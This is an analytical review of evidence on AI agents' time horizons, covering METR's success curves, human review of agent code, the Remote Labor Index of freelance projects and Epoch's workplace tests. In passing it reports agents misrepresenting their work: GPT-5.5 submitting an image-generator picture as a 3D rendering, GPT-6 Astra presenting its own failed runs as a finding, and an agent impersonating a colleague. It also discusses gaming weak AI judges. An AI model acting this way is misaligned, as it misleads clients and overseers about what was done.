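Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, "80 percent horizon" can mean two things. Moss's typical horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which its average success rate across all tasks of that length is 80 percent. Suppose an agent's chances on three one-hour tasks are 97, 80 and 35 percent, which are evenly spaced in log-odds. Its typical horizon is one hour, because it has an 80 percent chance on the middle task. But its average success rate is only 71 percent, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it, so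 its marginal horizon is shorter than an hour.

The typical and marginal horizons are the same at 50 percent reliability, but at 80 percent they differ by roughly a factor of ten in Moss's model. The gap is larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of under a minute. METR's first estimate was 15 minutes. For the best models in the data, the marginal horizon is about 6 minutes. Moss argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, since a person handing over a task seldom knows whether it is one of the hard ones.

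Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's estimates, pointed out in a reply to the post that METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks of a given length, including hard ones, so its 80 percent horizon is already close to the marginal version. Moss accepted that METR's figure is not the typical horizon but doubted that it matched the marginal one. Alex Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's analysis of modelling assumptions, also replied. He had built a similar model with separate task difficulties, and his marginal horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's.

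Barry guesses that this is because Moss pooled tasks that people had timed with tasks whose lengths METR's researchers had only estimated. The errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty, and a wider spread in difficulty shortens the marginal horizon. This seems plausible, since Moss's model treats every listed human time as exact, and Moss himself expected that handling the times better would narrow the gap. Moss's 6 minutes is therefore better read as a low estimate than as a correction to METR's numbers.

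Even a tenfold gap would change the dates only modestly. In Moss's projections, switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays a given 80 percent horizon by 0.9 years on the faster-than-exponential trends and 1.7 years on the exponential one.

### What repeated runs reveal

If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, the shape of the success curve is weak evidence about how an agent fails during a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are routine, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are unfamiliar, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task, but the agent succeeds on 45 percent of four-hour tasks and 36 percent of eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, the eight-hour rate would be 45 percent squared, or about 20 percent. The hazard appears to fall with task length because nearly all the successes on long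 tasks come from the routine ones.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises. Hamilton's estimates of κ are consistent with both, so the finding that changed Ord's mind does not establish that hazards fall within a task.

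Zhao shows that running the same task twice can help. In his model each task has its own difficulty Z, and the chance of success on one run is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where k now describes the hazard within a task. If the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is p², which equals exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k). That is the chance of a single success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The curve for two successes is therefore the curve for one success, shifted by 1/k doublings of task length. A constant hazard gives a shift of exactly one doubling. A falling hazard gives a larger shift and a rising hazard a smaller one. In the extreme case where an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the second run adds nothing and the shift is zero.

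Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. No model had a shift clearly above one doubling, so he found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the first suite, all five leading models had a shift clearly below one doubling, which suggests a rising hazard. The evidence from the newer suite was weaker. Among runs from separate batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault, three of five leading models had a shift clearly below one doubling. None of the ten leading models showed this when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

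The result rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data: runs are independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length, and a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Nobody has tested the last assumption because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. A shift below one might mean that errors compound as the agent works, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. The paper is new, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though he checked the proofs and results himself. The negative half of his argument is stronger because it follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on METR's data.

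### When retries help

A scaffold can let an agent try a task several times, which helps if the agent fails at random but not if it always fails the same tasks. METR's records show a good deal of consistent failure. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all runs had the same result for 83 percent of the pairings of a model and a task, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. He also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in a row half the time was only about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, this would require an 84 percent chance of success on each run, and with a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, the horizon would be about seven times shorter.

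The next table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds on a task at the 50 percent horizon. The mixed agent, which resembles METR's description of GPT-5, always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and is assumed to have an even chance on the rest.

| Attempts | Fails at random | Mixed | Always or never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% | 50% |
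| 10 | 99.9% | 67% | 50% |

The random agent exceeds 80 percent reliability by its third attempt. The mixed agent never gets above 67 percent, however many times it tries, because the remaining third of tasks require a better model. On these figures, retries can remove some of the delay between 50 and 80 percent reliability, but not most of it. Retries also help only if the successful attempt can be identified. A test suite can do that at almost no cost, but on a client's project a person would have to read each version.

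Where an attempt goes wrong matters too, because a scaffold often restores an agent to an earlier point instead of starting over. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, most of them attempts by teams of cooperating agents to answer research questions. The original error came at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In 35 runs, restoring the agents to the moment before the error would have been enough, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

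Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would not have changed the account name back.

The early errors don't establish that the hazard falls, because the sample contains only failures, and a constant hazard high enough to ruin most runs would also put most errors near the start. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with one instance reading each. In 37 of the 88 runs that came with human labels, it placed the origin of the error earlier than the step people had marked as decisive, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

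## Controlled tests of messy tasks and human review

Nearly all of METR's evidence comes from tasks that a program scores. Agents might fail real projects because the work is messier than the test tasks, or because the people who judge it want more than a program checks. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change only the task or only the scoring. METR has run most of these experiments.

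### Messier tasks, same marking

Kwa and colleagues used messiness scores to split the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half. A program scored every task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both halves, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign that progress on the messier tasks was leveling off.

Witkin argues that, because many of METR's tasks are unrealistic, METR should have led with the finding that no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half. According to METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work, which he quotes, automatic marking restricts the format of a solution and so leaves the agent fewer open questions and value judgments. Few of the HCAST tasks also require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly.

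The messier half is probably the better guide to how agents would do in an office. But if success on those tasks starts lower and rises at the same pace, the forecast is only delayed. If a model succeeds on 60 percent of cleaner tasks and 30 percent of messier tasks of the same length, the log-odds differ by 1.25. With a slope of β = 0.86, which corresponds to a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, the model's horizon on the messier tasks is 4.3 times shorter. The delay is 2.1 doublings, or nine months at METR's 131-day doubling time.

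The 30 percent figure is not directly comparable to METR's overall results. The best models in the 2025 paper completed about half of all the tasks, but that average includes 66 software chores that take a person less than a minute, which Kwa and colleagues did not score for messiness. The 30 percent figure also describes models released up to April 2025, when the best horizon was under two hours.

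The finding of equal progress is also dated. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out only four months before the last model that Kwa and colleagues tested. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 every major general-purpose model had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. If this training helps most on tidy tasks, progress since then could have been faster on the tidier half than on the messier half, and the 2025 comparison would not show it.

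Kwa and colleagues also sampled 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and read the records to see what had gone wrong.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

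The newer model, o1, had largely stopped repeating its mistakes, and half of its failures came from quitting too soon. The columns are not strictly comparable, because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to search for information. Early quitting fits with this, since an agent that gets no feedback has little evidence that its work is incomplete.

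### Two checks on real code

METR's tasks might be unusual, so Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of problems from large open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib. On this benchmark the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models released in 2024.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that inaccurate human times make progress on this more realistic work look too fast. The people who labeled SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took longer than those estimates, and the difference was largest on the easiest problems. Weaker models solve mostly easy problems, so the low estimates make their horizons too short and later growth look too steep.

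A more basic limit of this check is that SWE-bench Verified keeps only well-specified problems that a program can grade, which removes much of the messiness of real projects along with the unfair questions. A fast trend on the remaining problems shows that METR's result doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks, but not how agents would do with vague instructions or a human judge.

The five issues from METR's internal code repository come closer, because maintainers graded the solutions and the code was private, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. But five issues are too few to establish a trend. Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they conclude that progress could still be meaningfully slower on the full mix of work a software engineer does.

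### Solutions that pass the tests

METR began studying human review because of a randomized trial it ran in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a web summary of METR's work, repeats the figure. The result was surprising because many of the tasks took about an hour, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour. A tool that can do half of such tasks by itself should save time, so METR suspected that automatic scoring had made the model look more useful than it was.

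In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR tested this by scoring the same work in two ways. It took 18 issues from two projects in the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, which has about 100,000. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR restored the code to its state before each fix, installed everything the agent would need, and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to implement the issue in full.

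METR ran the original developer's tests for each issue on the agent's finished code. It had not shown the agent these tests, so the agent could not tailor its work to them. METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed the code by hand to judge whether a maintainer could merge it (accept it into the project) without substantial extra work. METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub.

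The agent passed the tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. None of the 15 solutions METR reviewed could be merged without changes.

| Defect | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
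| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of these defects, and a fifth of the solutions had all five. Apart from faults in the core function, the defects were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed, though only four passed, which is a very small sample. One of those four had a fault in its core function that the tests missed.

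In one of METR's examples, the issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters that consist of several codes. The original developer's 26 test cases cover empty strings, negative positions, family emoji and skin tones. A solution could pass all of them without including documentation or its own tests. Unlike the developer's version, the agent's version checks the type of each argument before doing anything else. Whether those checks are useful or unnecessary depends on the library's conventions.

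The study is good evidence that the marking matters, because only the marking differed between the two scores. The test results show that these issues were no harder than METR's usual tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon and the slope used above would pass about 44 percent of 1.3-hour tasks, which is close to 38 percent given the margin of error.

How far human review lowers the score is much less certain. Zero out of 15 is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true merge rate of up to 18 percent. For the four solutions that passed the tests, the upper limit is about 53 percent, so the study does not rule out that maintainers would accept half of an agent's passing solutions.

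If success under human review falls with task length at the same slope, the upper limit of 18 percent on the merge rate for 1.3-hour tasks implies a 50 percent horizon of about 13 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for the 38 percent pass rate. On that assumption, human review shortened this agent's horizon by a factor of at least 3.3. That is 1.7 doublings, or a little over seven months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The true factor could be much larger, about 17 if the merge rate were 5 percent.

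A solution that a maintainer rejects can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring the 15 solutions up to standard, and 26 minutes for those that passed the tests. The maintainers had needed 78 minutes to do the work themselves. On these numbers, handing the average issue to an agent saves time if instructing it and reading its code takes less than 36 minutes. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

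METR gives several reasons why the result might not carry over to other work. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules on style and documentation, most of which a small in-house tool would not need. METR also chose only issues with thorough tests, and those issues are probably clearer than most. The scaffold was basic, and adding a few good examples of the projects' conventions to the instructions might have closed part of the gap. Code that only AI agents will maintain might not need the same standards, although METR thinks this somewhat unlikely, since good tests and documentation help any project that grows.

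A maintainer merges a solution only if all five kinds of defect are absent. If an agent avoided each kind independently 80 percent of the time, it would avoid all five only 33 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, that figure would be 77 percent. An agent's merge rate can therefore stay near zero while its documentation, formatting and other weak areas steadily improve, and then climb quickly. METR saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make decent but incomplete progress on these softer goals, so a merge rate of zero in 2025 is a poor basis for predicting that the rate will be near zero later.

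### What later trials changed

The 19 percent slowdown describes the tools of early 2025, and METR has struggled to produce an equally clear estimate for newer ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes two difficulties. Developers now expect AI to speed up some of their work, and if they withhold that work from a trial that might forbid them to use AI, the trial misses the jobs where AI helps most and understates the benefit. Many developers also run several agents on different jobs at once, so the time spent on any one job is hard to interpret. METR has been changing its study design and exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

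METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a different design, in which every participant gets the same task and is randomly assigned an AI model. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those working with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those working with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

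With a fixed task, participants can't hold back the work they would rather do with AI. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working alone. A script's running time is also very easy to check, so a gain of 1.8 times on that kind of problem may not carry over to the kind of work METR's reviewers sent back in 2025.

### Tasks that need judgment

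METR's November 2026 update went further in changing the kind of task by including work that matters for automating AI research but has no answer a program could check, Newsroom America reports. Models had to design evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people.

However, METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. Either a design can clear METR's bar and still be of no use to its researchers, or the count of useful designs leaves out the latest models.

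It is also harder to establish a trend from these results than from pass rates. Calculating a time horizon requires a pass or fail for every run, while ratings against a standard give only a rough ranking. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

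### Length or checkability

Length does not seem to be the main obstacle, because if it were, agents would fail the longest projects however their work was graded. AI agents have ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, which means they rewrote it for another language or system while keeping its behavior. The port amounted to 535,496 lines and took 11 days. At an assumed 200 lines a day, a programmer would need more than ten years to write that much.

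The Bun port is unlike most long projects because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and the agents can run Bun's thorough test suite after each change to check whether they have broken anything.

The table puts the port beside the other results. The models differ from cell to cell, so only large differences mean anything.

| Length in human time | A program checks the result | People judge the result |
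|---|---|---|
| A few hours at most | 38% of attempts at 18 open-source issues passed the tests | None of 15 solutions to those issues could be merged |
| Usually a day or more | Agents ported Bun in 11 days | The best agent matched the freelancer on 16.1% of projects |

Agents do badly on the tasks in the right-hand column, even short ones. The port suggests that even a very long project can succeed with a good check.

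The port is one success, though, and nobody has counted the failures. METR requires a task to be a single coherent unit of work, and the port's half a million lines of code are split across many files that agents can translate largely separately. By that standard, the port might count as many medium-sized tasks plus the work of fitting them together, rather than one long task.

METR's success curves fall as tasks get longer, even when a program does the marking. This may be compatible with the port's result because in a port the agent runs the tests while it works. In the 18-task study, only the examiner ran the tests, after the agent had finished.

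A small extension of Ord's constant-hazard model shows how much this could matter. Let λ (lambda) be the number of serious errors an agent makes per hour of human working time, and let c be the share of those errors that a check exposes and the agent then repairs. The chance of finishing a task of length t without a remaining error is

p = exp(−λ × (1 − c) × t)

and the 50 percent horizon is 0.69 / (λ × (1 − c)). An agent that makes a serious error every five hours has the following horizons:

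| Share of errors caught and repaired | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 hours |
| 90% | 35 hours |
| 99% | 347 hours, about two months of full-time work |

The agent is equally capable in all three rows. In this model, length and checkability both contribute to failure. Errors build up as a task gets longer, and how many remain depends on the check. Client projects seldom have such a check, so an evaluator finds the errors after the agent has handed over its work and can no longer fix them.

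The model overstates the value of checks by assuming that an agent can repair whatever a check exposes. Many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined began with a bad plan that the agents would have followed again, and a failing test doesn't help an agent that keeps trying the same wrong idea.

Checkability does not explain every result either. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, although code is easier to test than monitoring. Other features probably matter too, such as how much an agent must know about the surrounding system.

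### Why training favors checkable work

The way companies train their models would produce much of this pattern. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that pass an automatic check, so it needs scoring that is quick, cheap and reliable. Coding and mathematics tasks can be scored this way, but choosing a new research direction can't, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Lee also points out that people may disagree about whether a finished job was done well.

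The scores used in training also determine which parts of a task the model learns. Suppose a company rewards solutions that pass a set of tests. A passing solution earns the same reward with or without clear documentation, so training does not favor documentation. The 18-task study fits this account, since solutions that passed the tests had almost as many of the softer defects as solutions that failed. The support is weak, because few solutions passed and METR did not study how Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained.

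Benchmarks add to the effect. Naam argues that tests a machine can mark favor clearly defined tasks, even within computer science. Tasks that a machine can mark are also good for training, so benchmark scores improve most where training has been most effective. In 2025, for example, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from about 75 to 85 percent, and on the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath from about 10 to 25 percent. Bengio and colleagues, who report these gains, add that companies sometimes tune their models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use.

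The main question is how much skill carries over from checkable tasks to work that no program can grade. If training on checkable tasks taught a general skill at getting things done, agents would improve at both kinds of work, and the gap would close by itself. Dwarkesh (2025) doubts this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He points out that companies pay an industry of suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A person doesn't need to rehearse every program before starting a job, so he takes the spending as a sign that the companies themselves expect their models to generalize poorly.

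Dwarkesh considers the objection that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. He agrees for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much other work depends on company-specific knowledge. The objection still weakens his evidence, because a company would buy Excel training under either theory. The purchases show that the training is worth its price, but not how well the models would have managed without it.

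METR's ratings for evaluation design rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year. This suggests that some skill does carry over, or that companies have found ways to train for judgment directly. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

Companies could close part of the gap without any new method, because that part comes from goals that could have been checked but weren't. Linting, formatting and typing errors appeared in about three quarters of the solutions that METR reviewed, and ordinary programs detect all of these. A developer could add those programs to the reward or have the agent run them before submitting.

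Documentation and readable code are harder, because somebody has to judge them. METR suggested in 2025 that language models might do this. If their judgments were good enough to train on, the gap between test scores and human reviews would be less likely to be a lasting barrier. But the judge has to be harder to fool than the tests were, because a model trained against a weak judge learns to produce work that scores well whether or not it is good. Researchers have tried one automated judge for whole freelance projects, and it failed.

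## Whole projects judged by people

The Center for AI Safety built that judge for the Remote Labor Index, which can also be used to test directly whether length explains failure. Some of its projects took a person a few hours and others more than a week. If length causes agents to fail, they should do worst on the longest projects.

### The projects and the reviewers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which accompanies the leaderboard, the team started with 550 past jobs from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and up to professional standard. Each project consists of the client's brief and files, which the agent receives, and the work the freelancer delivered.

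The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The team left out jobs that involve physical labor, direct dealings with the client, or results that take a long time to judge, such as a higher search ranking for a website. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, adds that reviewers had to be able to judge the result by eye or ear, so the index leans toward 3D models, video, graphics and sound. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another, which took 30 hours, asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

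The freelancers reported a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. The Center found that the times follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve). Given this median and mean, about two thirds of the projects must have taken between 3 and 45 hours. The median price was $200, and the whole set was worth almost $144,000, or roughly $21 per hour of work.

Three reviewers decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept each deliverable. Scale Labs reports that reviewers agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because nearly all the early deliverables failed. Two reviewers who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree on 95 percent of them. Outsiders can inspect only 10 of the 240 projects. Epoch AI's catalogue entry for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, is labeled "Not enough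 info".

### From 6 projects to 99

The published scores correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240.

| Agent | Score published | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
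| Claude Opus 5.5 | by November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last three scores come from the November 10 leaderboard, as reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The first rise, from 2.5 to 4.17 percent, amounted to four projects and could have been mostly luck. The latest rise could not have been, because Fable 5.2 matched or beat the freelancer on 99 projects and the sampling error on its score is about six points either way.

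The best agent therefore still fails most of the projects, though a much smaller share than in July. The next four models on the leaderboard, including Fable 5.2's predecessor Fable 5.1, scored only 17 to 22 percent. METR's curve implies a score of 57 percent for a 16-hour horizon, and 41.3 percent is much closer to that than 16.1 percent was. But the newest models probably have horizons longer than 16 hours, so the curve would imply a higher score for them.

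Fable 5 appears with two scores, 16.1 and 15.8 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had graded only 218 of its 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. It passed 35 of those 218, or 16.1 percent, and would have scored 14.6 percent if it had failed the other 22. The leaderboard now lists 38 passes out of 240, or 15.8 percent, so the evaluators probably graded the rest later and passed three of them. The small change would be unsurprising if the 22 projects covered the index's fields and levels of difficulty evenly, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports.

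Both the models and their working conditions improved over this period. In October 2025 each agent had a budget of $30 per project. Brand and Burnham report that the agents also had only one hour in total, on machines that lacked much of the relevant software. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75 percent after the organizers lengthened the time limit and installed more programs, so the one-hour limit was evidently not the main obstacle.

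By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The Center ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the scaffolds that programmers use, and added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. The budget rose to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The $150 cap is three quarters of what the median client paid a person.

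The Center also added a worker-critic loop, because agents tend to overrate their own work. A second agent opens the deliverable, compares it with the brief as a demanding client would, and sends it back for revision until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improved results and let agents use extra budget to produce better work.

The July leaderboard includes no old model in the new setup, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 4.17 to 8.33 percent came from Opus 4.8 and how much from its better tools. Most of the next jump, from 8.33 percent for Opus 4.8 to 15.8 percent for Fable 5, probably came from the model, because both used the same scaffold and Fable 5's larger budget mainly offset its higher prices.

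The failures of the first agents don't point to length as the main cause either. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6 percent of them, incomplete work such as cut-off videos in 35.7 percent, corrupt or wrong files in 17.6 percent, and inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views, in 14.8 percent. Some projects failed in more than one way. A time limit could have caused much of the incomplete work, and losing track of a long job could explain some of the inconsistencies, but neither explains amateurish work such as childish-looking illustrations.

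The faults were subtler by July. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5 produced a far better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center did not consider the result finished work.

### A judge that accepted too much

Human review of 240 projects is slow and expensive, so the Center tried to replace it with an automated judge. This agent opened the AI's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center calibrated the judge on four earlier models, setting a single threshold so that its overall pass rate roughly matched the 3.3 percent from human review. The Center then used the judge on two models not used in the calibration.

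| Model | Human reviewers | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

A little algebra shows how far the judge's standard slipped. Let p be the share of projects that people accept, s the share of those that the judge also accepts, and f the share of the rejected projects that the judge wrongly accepts. The judge's pass rate is then

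pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

For the earlier models, f, the rate at which the judge accepted bad work, was at most about 3 percent, even if the judge rejected every good deliverable. It was at least 12 percent for GPT-5.5 and at least 11 percent for Opus 4.8, even if the judge accepted every good deliverable. The judge was therefore about four times as likely to accept bad work from these two models.

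One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows why people judge the projects. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model was malformed and had no textures, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and submitted it as the rendering. A reviewer can discover this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the geometry. The Center argues that current agents are worst at operating such software, so an AI judge would have the same weakness as the AI it is grading.

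The critic in the worker-critic loop is also an AI, so it presumably overlooks some of the same faults. An agent that revises until the critic approves its work may fix the faults visible in a screenshot but leave the geometry broken. That would widen the gap between apparent and real quality for the models that use the loop.

The judge's ranking of the models did closely match the human one, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The judge can therefore help show which of two models is better, but it would have put the July scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 above the human score for Fable 5. The Center notes that OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval, its test of professional tasks. An automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

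### What a freelance brief leaves out

Human judges make the grading realistic, but the work is still more self-contained than most jobs. Brand and Burnham compared the index with GDPval and APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In all three, the agent receives one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in a single result. A person would usually ask questions, show a draft and learn halfway through that the client meant something else.

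The index and GDPval also supply all the information the task requires. An employee normally has to find it among many files and programs while following unstated company policies. Brand and Burnham consider this setup more realistic for freelancers, who work with less context. They expect AI that scores high on these tests to change professional work the way coding agents changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. They don't think high scores would mean that AI could replace whole jobs.

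The tests can also make agents look worse than they are. The index's Linux machines can't run Photoshop or Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable substitutes such as GIMP and FreeCAD. When an agent's scaffold included Google's Veo for making videos, the deliverable had Veo's faults, such as garbled text. Brand and Burnham also know little about how reviewers compare work, and say some may judge superficial features instead of thinking like a paying customer.

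Epoch AI has since restored some of the missing context by testing models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new hire. It got one attempt, with no human help.

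Epoch graded the results against a rubric of the points on which it would assess an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the points on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. At 65 percent, Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

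The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so severely that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A simple program checking for completion would probably have passed the experiment because it ran and produced data, but someone who understood its purpose would not have. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still made a chart too crowded to communicate its point.

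The average rubric score can rise for a long time before any task becomes safe to delegate, as can the merge rate for code. One task, basic chart-making, has already become safe to delegate. Epoch dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered lowers the average, so comparing successive versions of the test would understate progress.

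A second test followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the employee standard. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent on the freelance projects, since an employee whose manager rejected six pieces of work in ten would not meet the standard either. Epoch's evidence comes from one small workplace and about a dozen tasks, but it is closer to ordinary office work than anything in the freelance index.

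### Success that does not fall with length

In July the Center tested the assumption behind task horizons on its own data. It grouped the projects by how long the freelancer had taken and compared each model's pass rate, as judged by people, across the groups. The pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, and the Center concluded that the horizon method does not work on the index.

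If an agent's success rate does not fall with task length, the slope β of METR's curve is zero and the curve gives no time horizon. A slope close to zero gives an absurd horizon. The table shows what different slopes would imply for an agent that passes 15.8 percent of the index overall, as Fable 5 did.

| Slope β | Success on a 3-hour project | Success on a 45-hour project | Fitted 50 percent horizon |
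|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 29% | 4% | about 1 hour |
| 0.1 | 18% | 14% | 2 thousandths of a second |
| 0 | 16% | 16% | none |
| −0.1 | 14% | 18% | over 200 million hours |

The first row uses a slope typical of METR's tasks. An agent with that slope would succeed about seven times as often on the short projects as on the long ones. The Center's lines look like the last two rows. The horizon also means something different in the last row, where the agent would succeed more than half the time only on projects longer than 200 million hours.

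Small numbers could hide a real decline, especially for models that pass almost nothing. The uncertainty in an estimated slope is roughly

standard error ≈ 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p) × v)

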